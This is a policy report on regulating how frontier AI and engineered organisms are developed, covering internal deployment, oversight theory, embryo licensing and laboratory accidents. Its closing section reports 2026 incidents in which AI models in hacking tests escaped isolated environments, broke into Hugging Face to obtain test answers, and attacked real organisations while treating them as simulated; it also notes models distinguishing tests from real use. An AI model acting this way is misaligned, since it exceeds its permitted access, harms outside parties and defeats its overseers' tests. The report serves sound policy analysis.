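# Regulating how AI and synthetic biology are developed, not only the finished products

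## What does it mean to regulate a process rather than a product?

Process regulation governs how people make a technology, while product regulation governs the finished product, usually from the time it is sold or released. For example, a manufacturer must make sure that a toaster is safe before shops stock it, but product-safety law does not cover the manufacturer's prototypes. Product regulation is poorly suited to artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology (the design and construction of organisms, or parts of them, with new functions). An AI company can use a new model in its own research long before any customer has access to it, and a laboratory can build a dangerous microbe that nobody intends to sell. Governments have started to write rules for these earlier stages, but researchers, companies and regulators disagree about how far such rules should go.

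The development process is everything a developer does before release, including design, training or building, testing, and use within the developer's organisation.

### Three meanings of "process"

Writers on regulation use the word in three ways, and some of their disagreements come down to vocabulary.

Sometimes "process" means the technique used to make a product. *The Governance of Engineering Biology* (2025), a report by the Regulatory Horizons Council, an independent committee that advises the UK government, describes the European Union's regime for genetically modified crops as process-based in this sense. The EU rules apply to a crop because breeders used genetic modification, whatever traits the plant ends up with. Such a rule has a process trigger, while a rule with a product trigger applies because of the finished product's properties, such as its toxicity or its ability to spread.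 People have long disagreed about which trigger suits engineered organisms, mostly in debates about crops.

"Process" can also mean the development activity itself. Such rules govern the conditions in which staff may grow a modified microbe, the tests a company must run on a partly trained model, or the security around a model that nobody outside the company has used. The rest of this report is mainly about these rules.

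In the third usage, a process rule requires a firm to manage its risks in an orderly way but lets the firm choose the methods and often the exact result. This is usually called management-based regulation, a name introduced by Coglianese and Lazer (2003) in *Management-Based Regulation*. They noted that earlier scholars had called much the same thing "process-based" standards. That label is still used in places. For example, Coglianese and Starobin (2020) list "process standards" among the keywords of a later chapter, also titled *Management-Based Regulation*.

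A law can be process regulation in one of these senses but not another. The UK's 2014 contained-use regulations have a process trigger, since they apply to work with genetically modified organisms as such, and they also govern development, since they set conditions for laboratories and fermentation plants. The Regulatory Horizons Council would keep early oversight but change the trigger. It recommends governing these products "from the earliest stages of development" according to their properties as those emerge. It treats the slogan "regulate the product, not the process" as shorthand, because how a firm makes a product often affects the product's risk.

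AI law also mixes process and product. Legislators often identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the developer used to train them. This is a process trigger in form, because it depends on how the developer made the model, but legislators use it as a rough sign of what the model can do, which is a property of the product.

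### Three kinds of rule, and a carton of milk

Coglianese and Lazer sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. Technology-based regulation applies when the firm acts, specifying the equipment or steps it must use. Performance-based regulation applies to the output, specifying a result the firm must reach or avoid. Management-based regulation applies while the firm is planning, requiring it to identify hazards, choose controls, monitor them, and correct what goes wrong. "Output" includes accidents and pollution as well as goods, so a cap on workers' exposure to a chemical counts as performance-based even though it concerns what happens inside the factory.

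American milk is a convenient example because all three kinds of rule apply to it.

The technology-based rule prescribes a method. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory pasteurization for all milk and milk products in final package form*, a dairy must heat every particle of ordinary milk to 161 °F (72 °C) for at least 15 seconds, to 145 °F (63 °C) for 30 minutes, or to one of several higher temperatures for a shorter time. Dairies may use another method only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recognised it as equally effective at killing dangerous microbes.

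The performance-based rule is a limit of 20,000 bacteria per millilitre for pasteurized milk, set in the FDA's *Standards for Grade "A" Milk and/or Milk Products* (2013). Under the 2023 revision of the same FDA model code, officials take at least four samples of each product from each plant in any six-month period. They send a warning if two of the last four samples exceed a limit, and suspend the plant's permit or go to court if three of the last five do.

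Under the management-based rule, the firm writes its own safety plan. Since 1999 dairies have been able to join a voluntary scheme based on Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The FDA's *Dairy Grade A Voluntary HACCP* describes the scheme as an alternative to the numerical ratings that inspectors had long given to plants. Coglianese and Lazer describe how HACCP works in the food industry generally. The firm draws a flow chart of production and lists what could go wrong at each step. It then finds the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and sets a limit for each. It decides how and how often to take readings, what to do when one falls outside its limit, and which records to keep. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and can take their own samples.

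Each rule misses something. An inspector can verify the heating rule from a temperature chart, but correctly heated milk can still pick up bacteria from a dirty filling machine. Testing against the bacteria limit can detect this contamination, but only after the milk is made and only in the batches that officials sample. A good hazard plan would identify the filling machine as a risk in advance, but if a plan leaves it out, an inspector who knows the plant less well than its managers do may not notice.

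Coglianese and Lazer base the choice of rule on two conditions. Performance rules will work if government can measure the harmful output cheaply. Technology rules will work if firms in the sector are alike and their technology is stable, because the same requirements then suit every firm. Where neither condition holds, the theoretical case for management-based rules is strongest, since firms know far more than government about their own hazards. Frontier AI looks like that last case. Its methods change quickly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the world. Much laboratory biology is better suited to technology rules, because a standard set of doors, cabinets and procedures will contain many different microbes.

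Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that this argument has a weak point, because the firm that knows its hazards best has no automatic reason to spend money on them or to reveal what it knows. Much therefore depends on how the rules are designed. Massachusetts, for instance, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and have a certified planner approve it, but does not require them to carry it out. The evidence on whether management-based rules have made industries safer is mixed enough to need separate treatment.

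The federal milk-heating rule is an imperfect example because, although it specifies temperatures, it only forbids selling or shipping milk that has not gone through the process. A dairy that heats a batch badly and pours it down the drain has not broken the rule. The kind of development rule that matters for AI and synthetic biology would apply even to a developer who never sold anything.

### A frontier model from data to release

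Such a rule needs something to apply to, and someone able to check it. Both change as development proceeds.

The developer of a frontier model starts by gathering and filtering text, images, computer code and other data. At this stage, an inspector could examine the datasets and the records of what staff kept or removed. Few people outside the company can see any of this, apart from vendors who sold it some of the data.

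Pretraining comes next. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are its weights. Training software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer errors on the data. During training, the developer has logs of the run and saved copies of the unfinished model, which evaluators could test. A company that rents computers to the developer can see how many chips the developer is using and for how long, but it usually does not know what the model is learning to do.

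Further training, or post-training, turns this raw model into something useful, for example by rewarding it for good answers or completed tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this stage and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. An inspector who left after pretraining would therefore miss a growing share of the gains. There may also be several models to inspect by this stage. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research.

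Testing produces the most readable evidence of any development stage: scores, transcripts, and reports on dangerous abilities. Outside evaluators may see some of it if the developer or the law gives them access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes the evidence less reliable than it looks.

The next stage, often before any release, is internal deployment, in which the organisation that built a system uses it for real work. For example, a company might give its AI coding tool access to its own software. Kwon and Casper distinguish this from development because the system is already operating and producing value, but it is part of the development process in a broader sense because it happens before release. An inspector would need to look at more than the model, since staff may have given it permission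 to change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, and may change those permissions from week to week. Staff can also go gradually from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily, without any moment that clearly counts as deployment.

Employees can watch this happen, but hardly anyone outside the company can, and regulators know only what the company tells them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, notes that outside researchers may understand internally deployed systems least. It also reports concern that internal use could be a legal loophole.

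Outsiders can learn much more about an AI system once it is released. Customers complain, researchers test the system, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can study the model itself, but the developer can no longer recall it.

Most product law applies at this last step, using the phrase "placing on the market", which means first making a product available to others commercially. Under the EU's AI Act, a free product can qualify. The Act also uses the term "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's "own use", and Kwon and Casper read it as covering at least some internal deployment. As of January 2026, the California and New York laws on frontier AI defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and dealt with internal use in separate provisions. A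 US federal bill introduced in September 2025 defined deployment as release or access "outside the custody of the developer", so a company that kept a powerful model entirely to itself would not count as deploying it.

### An engineered organism from design to sale

In biology, a researcher usually starts by designing a DNA sequence on a computer, perhaps with the help of an AI model trained on biological data. At this stage, only the sequence and the researcher's notes exist, and only the researcher and close colleagues can see them.

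The DNA order is the first point at which someone outside the laboratory routinely learns something about the work. Most laboratories buy made-to-order DNA, so they send a supplier the sequence, a name, a delivery address and a means of payment. The supplier can then compare the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is, which is called gene synthesis screening. It may still see only part of the design, because a customer can split an order among several companies.

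Back in the laboratory, researchers construct the design by joining the pieces of DNA and putting them into living cells. An inspector would now find physical things such as tubes of DNA, frozen cell stocks and notebooks. Colleagues can see them, and so can the institution's biosafety committee, if it has one and the researchers have described the work accurately.

During contained testing, the organism grows in a flask, a fermenter or a sealed greenhouse, and inspecting the physical barriers becomes as important as inspecting the organism. In the UK, the Health and Safety Executive enforces the contained-use regulations with the environment department. The Regulatory Horizons Council reports that manufacturers can generally work at containment level 1, the lowest, and that the requirement has not held back product development.

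A field trial puts the organism outdoors. Regulators normally know about it in advance because the developer needs a permit, and neighbours may know too. Inspectors can observe how the organism behaves in a real environment, which no greenhouse fully reproduces, but by then any organism that can spread has had a chance to do so.

When a product goes on sale, it faces scrutiny from food, drug, chemical or environmental regulators, depending on its use, and from buyers and rivals. Many products reach this point without a field trial. In most industrial biotechnology, firms use living microbes to make something that is not alive, such as a flavouring or an ingredient for detergent, and the microbes stay in the tank. A regulator who examined only the flavouring would learn little about the microbe that made it or how well the factory contained that microbe.

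Outsiders first see the work at different stages in synthetic biology and AI. A biologist who buys DNA has to show a supplier at least part of the design near the beginning, but an AI developer can go from raw data to a model it has used internally for months while its suppliers see little more than how much computing it uses.

### Infrastructure

Those suppliers belong to the infrastructure of the two fields: the equipment and services that many developers need and few make for themselves.

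In AI, infrastructure means specialised chips, the data centres that house, power and cool them, and the cloud services through which companies rent them by the hour. "Compute" covers the chips and the software and facilities needed to run them. Compute is a large part of the cost of a leading system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing such a system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

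In synthetic biology, infrastructure means the companies that supply made-to-order DNA, the machines that synthesise it, and automated laboratories, where robots run experiments that a customer may have specified from another country. These all need far less capital than a large data centre, so regulators have more places to watch, and each is easier to replace.

The infrastructure used to develop AI and synthetic biology is also sold as a product, so ordinary product law applies to it. A chip must meet electrical standards, and a buyer can reject DNA that contains errors. These rules cover the quality of the chip or the DNA, but overseeing development depends on knowing what the customer intends to build. A supplier is often the only outsider who can ask about this, and only while the customer keeps buying. A company that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to observe its training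 runs, and a laboratory with its own synthesis machine can print short stretches of DNA without sending the sequence to anyone.

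## Why does oversight usually begin at the market?

A regulator who knows nothing about a company's training runs or a laboratory's experiments can still buy the finished product and test it. Development work is harder to find and test. It also has legal protections that products lack, and it often falls between the jurisdictions of agencies that legislators created to regulate particular kinds of product. Two well-known theories, Collingridge's dilemma and the "pacing problem", offer more general explanations, but they are better at explaining why rules come late than why they are weak.

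### What a sale gives a regulator

Oversight usually begins at the market because a sale is a convenient point for a legal duty to start. A sale happens on a known date, in a known country, between parties whom officials can usually identify, so a company cannot easily argue that the law does not yet apply. After the sale, customers and competitors also produce evidence without the regulator asking for it.

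In the United States, oversight of genetic engineering research could depend on whether the work was meant to lead to a product for sale. *Oversight of emerging science and technology* (Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues, 2019), a review by the research institute RAND Europe for the health charity Wellcome, describes how two federal bodies shared the task. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, had authority over research at institutions that took federal money. The Food and Drug Administration had authority over private research only if it was aimed at a product for the American market. Neither body reviewed private research outside these categories unless the researchers volunteered it.

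A finished product also stays the same long enough to test. Inspectors can measure the insulation on one toaster and expect the next one off the line to match. A half-built toaster with bare wires would fail the same test, but inspectors could not tell from that whether the factory was dangerous. A rule for unfinished work has to cover the surroundings, such as who may handle the prototype and what staff do if it catches fire, which are harder to reduce to a number in a standard.

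Kwon and Casper add that customers help keep products stable, because businesses that build on a released AI model want versions that behave predictably. Models used inside the company don't face this pressure, so staff can retrain a model on the company's own code every day, connect it to other systems, or split it into several variants. In one of their examples, a company assesses a model in January and makes small changes throughout February. By March the model's abilities may be quite different, although no single change seemed large enough to report.

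### Research, secrecy and divided agencies

The law gives research special protection. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that some countries protect freedom of research in their constitutions. In the United States, the protection rests on an informal bargain made after the Second World War, in which the government funds science and largely lets scientists run it. Newer laws also protect research. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. It also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, although Kwon and Casper argue that a company using AI to speed up work on its next commercial model should not qualify.

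Politics reinforces this protection. The UCLA article points out that people can usually name an innovation's benefits in advance, and that particular firms and customers will soon enjoy them. The harms tend to be unforeseen, delayed and spread across the public. A company that opposes an early rule can therefore say what the rule would cost it, but the rule's supporters often can't identify the people it would protect.

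Developers also have good commercial reasons to keep early work secret, since an AI company's training methods and test results are worth a great deal to its rivals. Kwon and Casper accept that a regulator that collected them might lose them to hackers or have to publish them under transparency laws. An agency needs secure premises and expert staff to receive such material safely, and few legislatures have funded either.

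Secrecy can also stop one regulator from learning what another already knows. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare genetic disorder, died in a gene therapy trial after his immune system reacted to the virus that carried the corrected gene. According to Gunashekar and colleagues, the FDA had approved a change in how the researchers gave the virus but had not told the NIH's advisory committee, which reviewed such trials in public. Investigators also found earlier trials in which researchers had reported serious harm to the FDA but not to the committee. Some researchers had misunderstood which body needed the reports, and the FDA treated the reports it received as confidential.

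That confusion arose over a single medical treatment, but general-purpose techniques create a wider problem. A developer may not know for years whether the result will be a drug, a crop or an industrial enzyme, each of which has its own regulator. Thierer (2022), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that congressional committees and federal agencies still follow "analog-era lines" that no longer match the technology. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* (2025) similarly warns that digital innovations can "fall through the cracks" between institutions. The responsible agency usually becomes clear once a company decides what it is selling.

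### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known general account of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a young technology is easy to control, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling quote the other half of his argument in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

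Regulators learn a technology's effects late because those effects depend on what people do with it. By then the technology is harder to control, because companies and customers have come to rely on it and resist changes. This happened with public-key encryption, which lets two people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Researchers at Stanford announced it in 1976. The US government already restricted exports of encryption, but its first major attempt to shape how the public used the new technique came in 1993, when it promoted a "Clipper chip" that would have let its agencies read coded messages. By then large computer companies such as Apple and Microsoft saw strong encryption as a selling point, and they joined privacy groups in opposing the chip. Gunashekar and colleagues report that 318 of the 320 responses to a public consultation did not support the plan, and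 the government retreated.

However, *Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against several decades of experience and finds that it is real but hinders control less than Collingridge's starkest wording implies. Industrial countries did clean up car pollution, though only after they had let millions of dirty cars onto the road. When a new machine emits familiar pollutants, regulators understand the harm even if they do not understand the machine. In such cases oversight starts late and then catches up, which is tolerable as long as the damage is reversible.

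In the article's three most useful cases for judging early oversight, the danger came from research itself. These were the first experiments in joining DNA from different organisms, later work to make lethal influenza viruses spread more easily, and particle colliders that a few physicists feared could destroy the Earth. So little was known that experts disagreed about whether the catastrophic risks existed at all. Control was still strong, because public bodies paid for much of the work and could attach conditions to the money, and the scientists formed a small community whose members could persuade one another. In both biological cases, research stopped for a time while experts assessed the danger. The article also acknowledges that, with so little knowledge, the good outcomes may have been luck.

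In these cases, the authorities made up for their ignorance with leverage over researchers, so ignorance alone does not make early oversight weak. They have much less leverage over frontier AI, where private companies fund the work. ICFG (2024), a European think tank, argues that there is very little public oversight of how emerging technologies in general are developed because a small number of mainly commercial organisations control most of the research. Collingridge's dilemma is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules too soon, but it does little to justify leaving companies' early work unreported, since reports would supply some of the missing knowledge.

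Collingridge recommended alternatives to simply waiting, including keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and preventing any one technology from becoming too entrenched. Genus and Stirling complain that writers often cite his dilemma and ignore these remedies. He preferred many small units to a few large, specialised and expensive ones, because society can change course more easily with small units. Frontier AI, with its very large data centres, has developed in the opposite direction.

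### The pacing problem

The pacing problem arises when technology changes faster than law. The essay *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) credits the writer Larry Downes with the best statement of it. He argued in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. A legislature may take years to pass an act and years more to amend it, and by then engineers may have abandoned the technique the act describes.

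This explains why laws go out of date, but an outdated law can be too strict as easily as too weak. In *Regulating revolutions*, Zakaria (2024) gives the example of the EU's directive on genetically modified organisms, which effectively kept genetic changes out of crops and animals meant for food for years, even as the techniques changed drastically. European plant breeders would have faced less regulation if the law had been updated sooner.

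Recent AI legislation is further evidence that slow lawmaking is not the main problem. California and New York passed their frontier AI laws in 2025, while the technology was still young, but they required public transparency reports only when a developer releases a model to outsiders. Kwon and Casper attribute such gaps to legislators' assumptions, inherited from product law, that development ends before deployment begins and that the danger comes from outside users. Passing laws faster under the same assumptions would have left the same gaps.

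Some delay is also deliberate. *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) compares regulation to a "real option", a business term for the right to make an investment later, when more is known. Only some of the feared problems will occur, so a legislator who waits avoids writing rules for the others. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that governments in a hurry to deal with new technology may sacrifice the durability and generality that make law valuable. Both arguments have force when mistakes are easy to correct, but less when the harm would be irreversible or when nobody is collecting the information that would show when to stop waiting.

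Not every gap needs a new statute. Crootof and Ard argue in *Structuring Techlaw* (2021) that the main task is to resolve familiar kinds of legal uncertainty in new settings. One such uncertainty is whether the EU's phrase "putting into service" covers an AI company's use of its own model. Officials or judges could settle this by interpreting the existing text.

### The circle of information and authority

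Kwon and Casper combine several of these causes to explain why internal AI systems escape oversight. An AI system that writes code for its own successor is doing useful work and taking part in research at the same time. A narrow research exemption would burden ordinary experiments, but a broad one would let companies describe almost anything as research.

Competition adds to the difficulty because the company that first gets a very capable system working internally can use it to do research faster, and that advantage compounds. Strong security, such as isolating the system from the internet and monitoring staff with access, costs money and slows the work. A company therefore has the most reason to hurry when its internal model is most worth stealing.

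The most distinctive part of their account concerns the order in which regulators work. An agency normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority before it demands information, checks compliance and punishes violations. With an internal AI system, that first step may depend on how much computation went into training, what the system can do and how staff use it. Only the company knows these things, and the agency cannot compel the company to reveal them until it has shown that the law applies.

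Kwon and Casper illustrate this circular problem with the US federal bill of September 2025, which would let officials request code, training data and model weights from any developer it covers, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. A company could run a powerful internal system for years, in breach of its duty to take part in the bill's programme, and officials might learn of it only if an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

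This argument rests on a reading of legal texts, most of them only months old when it was made, and not on cases in which a regulator tried to investigate and failed. It is also stronger for some facts than for others. A regulator hardly needs special powers to identify the leading AI developers, which are few and famous. It is much harder to find out which unreleased systems they are running and what those systems can do. New York's law requires large developers to register, which gives officials a list of companies but not of their internal models.

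Legislators can require developers to report their work without waiting for regulators to ask. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies must submit trial plans in advance and that nuclear inspectors work on site, so neither secrecy nor technical complexity rules out early oversight.

### How general is the weakness?

RAND Europe has done two reviews for Wellcome on the oversight of emerging technology, and neither supports a simple rule that oversight is weak before a product is sold and strong afterwards.

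The 2019 review by Gunashekar and colleagues covers ten cases, from mobile banking in Kenya to digital government in Estonia. Two of them, early genetic engineering in the United States and embryo research in the UK, directly concern laboratory research, and in both cases oversight covered the research itself. RAND and Wellcome chose the ten from suggestions and online searches, so the review cannot be used to estimate how common early oversight is, but it does show that such oversight can last for decades.

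The second review, RAND's *State-of-play and future trends on the development of oversight frameworks* (2024), covers four fields: engineering biology, human embryology, neurotechnology and organoids, which are laboratory-grown tissues that mimic organs. It also considers how AI and data platforms affect all four. Zakaria, Howard and colleagues (2024) found that oversight has a different weakness in each field. Organoids have no specific framework and depend on broader rules for stem cells and medical research. Embryology has specific laws, but some are outdated. In neurotechnology, the needs they identified include stronger surveillance after products reach the market.

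Engineering biology has many rules, but they vary between countries and uses. In *Is policy keeping up with science and technology breakthroughs?*, a commentary for Wellcome, Vázquez describes researchers finding their way through a "complex labyrinth" of sometimes conflicting rules. A laboratory may face heavy paperwork and still do something dangerous that the paperwork doesn't cover.

The 2024 study relied on documents, interviews, case studies and expert opinion, which are better suited to mapping oversight than to measuring its strength. Wellcome also funds research and wants rules that let science proceed as well as prevent harm. Even so, the findings vary, which counts against any explanation that makes weak early oversight inevitable. Embryology is the clearest exception to this weakness among the fields in the two reviews.

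### Embryo research in the UK

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes research on human embryos in the UK illegal without a licence, even if no one intends to sell the result. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) issues the licences, considers research projects case by case, and can change or revoke a licence if it has concerns. As of 2019, a new licence lasted two years and a renewal up to four. Researchers may not keep an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

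Gunashekar and colleagues trace the system to the 1978 birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Public concern led the government to appoint a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose 16 members included theologians, lawyers and social workers. The committee reported in 1984, but legislation was slow to follow, so the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body in 1985. Critics said that this body could not put enough pressure on practitioners to follow its guidelines. The HFEA, which had legal powers, later replaced it.

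Licensing was easier for embryo research because the work is easy to define. A researcher either has a human embryo in the dish or does not, and an inspector can count the days. Nothing in AI development is as easy to define, although the amount of computation used in training comes closest. Embryos are also hard to obtain except through fertility clinics, which need their own HFEA licences.

The public's objections also helped Parliament avoid Collingridge's dilemma. Many people objected to experiments on embryos as such, whatever the experiments might lead to, so Parliament could decide what society would tolerate without predicting the effects of a future product. It left many of the harder questions to the HFEA, which has lay members and whose chair cannot be a scientist. With AI and most biology, people worry instead about what the work might cause, and evidence about that is harder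 to get in advance.

The Act also avoids the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. Because the research is illegal without a licence, scientists have to describe their plans to the HFEA, so the HFEA does not have to discover them first. Scientists had reasons to accept this. Their professional bodies had already tried licensing, and a licence gave controversial work a legitimacy it would otherwise have lacked.

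The system does not seem to have seriously harmed the science. Gunashekar and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis which found that the UK produced more than its expected share of papers on human embryonic stem cells, which the analyst attributed to permissive policy. A comparison between countries cannot separate the effects of licensing, funding and talent. But American researchers derived the first human embryonic stem cell lines five years before British researchers did, and some critics blame the time it took to amend the Act. Parliament did not widen the permitted purposes of embryo research until 2001.

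Enforcement has also been weak at times. In the financial year 2001–02, the HFEA visited only 11 of the 119 licensed fertility centres, and five of those had under-reported the number of treatments they carried out. These failures concerned treatment, not research, and Gunashekar and colleagues found no link to any threat to public safety. Still, the failures show that a regulator can have full legal authority over an activity and know little about it.

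The Act is becoming outdated. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, and Zakaria describes a UK-led voluntary code for this work as a stopgap in the absence of enforceable rules. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, wrote in its *Impact Report 2024* that the Act needs a review so that regulators can respond faster to scientific advances. Parliament made the system workable by tying it to a clearly defined object, the embryo, but researchers can now study early human development without using one.

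## What harm can arise before release?

A check at release can protect a technology's customers, but it comes too late for anyone harmed while the developer is still building, testing or using it. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, makes this argument for AI in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It contrasts these models with cars, toys and medical devices, which manufacturers test before sale because the main danger is to their users. A powerful AI model can also endanger people who never use it, even before anyone outside the company has access. Someone may steal the model, an employee may misuse it, or it may do damage that nobody asked for while the company is training or using it.

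METR accepts that release tests are probably necessary, because they can catch a model that would help customers commit cybercrime or build weapons. But it objects that AI companies and outside evaluators, including METR itself, had concentrated on these tests and neglected the earlier stages. It argues that, at a minimum, companies should test a model for dangerous abilities before their own staff use it widely.

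*AI Behind Closed Doors* argues that harm can also arise during internal deployment, when a company uses its own system, often with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have. The primer concentrates on two dangers. Staff might do AI research with a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and so lose control of the systems that follow. Or a company might gain great power from its internal systems without anyone outside noticing. As an example of how long internal deployment can last, the primer cites GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for about six months before releasing it in March 2023.

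The longer a company uses a model internally before release, the greater the chance of a serious incident in that period. For example, if a hypothetical company uses a new model internally for six months, and each month carries a 0.5% chance of a serious incident, the chance of getting through all six months safely is 0.995⁶, or about 97%. That leaves about a 3% chance of a serious incident before any release test, and even a perfect test at the end of the six months would not reduce it. If five companies were in the same position, the chance that at least one of them had an incident would be about 14%.

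The 0.5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the risk stays constant and that one month's outcome does not affect the next. The real risk might rise as staff give the model more access, or fall as they learn to supervise it. Nobody has the data to estimate the rate of catastrophes, but both technologies now have a record of lesser incidents.

### Laboratory accidents

Biology has a longer record of harm before release than AI does. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham Medical School, fell ill with smallpox, ten months after the world's last natural case. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died in September. Her mother also caught the disease but survived, and the head of the laboratory, Henry Bedson, took his own life.

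A government inquiry under the microbiologist Reginald Shooter concluded that Parker had caught a strain from the laboratory, and it criticised the laboratory's safety practices. The inquiry thought the virus had most likely travelled up a service duct, although she might have caught it from a person or an object. When the Health and Safety Executive prosecuted the university, defence experts disputed the duct theory and the court acquitted the university. Nobody has since established how the virus reached her.

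World Health Organization (WHO) inspectors had visited a few months earlier and had doubts about the facilities, but the laboratory was due to stop its smallpox work at the end of the year. Bedson had told the WHO that the amount of work was declining, but the inquiry found that it had increased as he tried to finish his research before the closure. The inspectors had relied on the laboratory to tell them how much smallpox work it was doing, which they needed to know to judge the danger.

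In the spring of 2004, two researchers at a national virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, the respiratory disease that had caused an international epidemic the year before. One of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others. A total of nine people fell ill, and the authorities put hundreds of their contacts under observation. Neither researcher was known to have worked with live virus. Chinese investigators blamed a batch of virus that staff had tried to make harmless and then used in an ordinary laboratory without properly checking that the treatment had worked. WHO experts had serious concerns about how and where the institute handled and stored the virus.

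Harm can also come from a factory whose products are safe. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out among cattle in southern England, near a site at Pirbright that a research institute shared with a vaccine manufacturer. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old drains, and that vehicles had carried contaminated soil off the site. The organisations involved had known that the drains needed work but had not settled who would pay for it.

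Investigators could trace these outbreaks because the diseases were otherwise absent from the area at the time, which made even a single case suspicious. If a laboratory leaked a common microbe, doctors would probably take the first cases for ordinary infections. The documented escapes are therefore likely an undercount, though nobody knows by how much.

### Theft and misuse by insiders

If a developer stops staff from using a model or withdraws it from customers, the risks from that use stop too. But METR points out that once a model's weights exist, someone can steal them, even if the developer ends the training run. A thief would also escape the monitoring and filters that the company applies to its customers, so a good result in a release test would offer the public little protection.

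Thieves may also want other parts of the development process. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files described equipment for training models, which tests of a finished model would not cover.

Employees can also misuse a model without taking it out of the company. METR worries that a few people might use a very capable system in secret, for ideological or practical reasons. Secrecy would also stop everyone else from preparing. For example, if a company tells nobody that its model can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene, people have no reason to learn to distrust pictures.

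This argument is so far mostly hypothetical for AI, but biology has at least one probable case. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the killer was an authorised worker using material that nobody had meant to release. Cabinets, filters and protective clothing prevent accidents, but they do little to stop an authorised worker from deliberately misusing the material.

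### AI systems acting outside their instructions

In January 2025, METR warned that AI systems might cause harm during training or internal use, but it had few real cases to cite. AI companies provided several such cases in 2026.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported an intrusion into its systems on July 16 (Metz, *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. Staff had been testing how well the models could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse such work so that the test would show their full ability. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

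OpenAI found no sign that the models had any aim beyond passing the test. Its security staff noticed the activity, and Hugging Face separately detected and stopped it. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. A rule that took effect at release would never have applied to the prototype.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In three incidents, the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises. In one incident, a model reached a database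 containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems before it disappeared from the internet about an hour later. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in.

At first Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. It changed its assessment in September, after finding a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as severe. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote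 about their own beliefs.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the target was a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, it still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. A third model, an internal research prototype, stopped by itself once it learned that the target was real, but Anthropic found that it carried on in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck.

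These results are a problem for anyone who relies on tests before release. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this serious, partly because it had never tried an exercise that mixed real and simulated clues and could not be solved by permitted means. It has since added one. The tested versions also lacked safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic's checks suggest that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. The public was therefore exposed to a more dangerous configuration during testing than it would have been after release.

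However, all four of Anthropic's break-ins, and OpenAI's, happened during tests meant to measure danger. A law that required more such tests without requiring developers to contain them could increase the risk.

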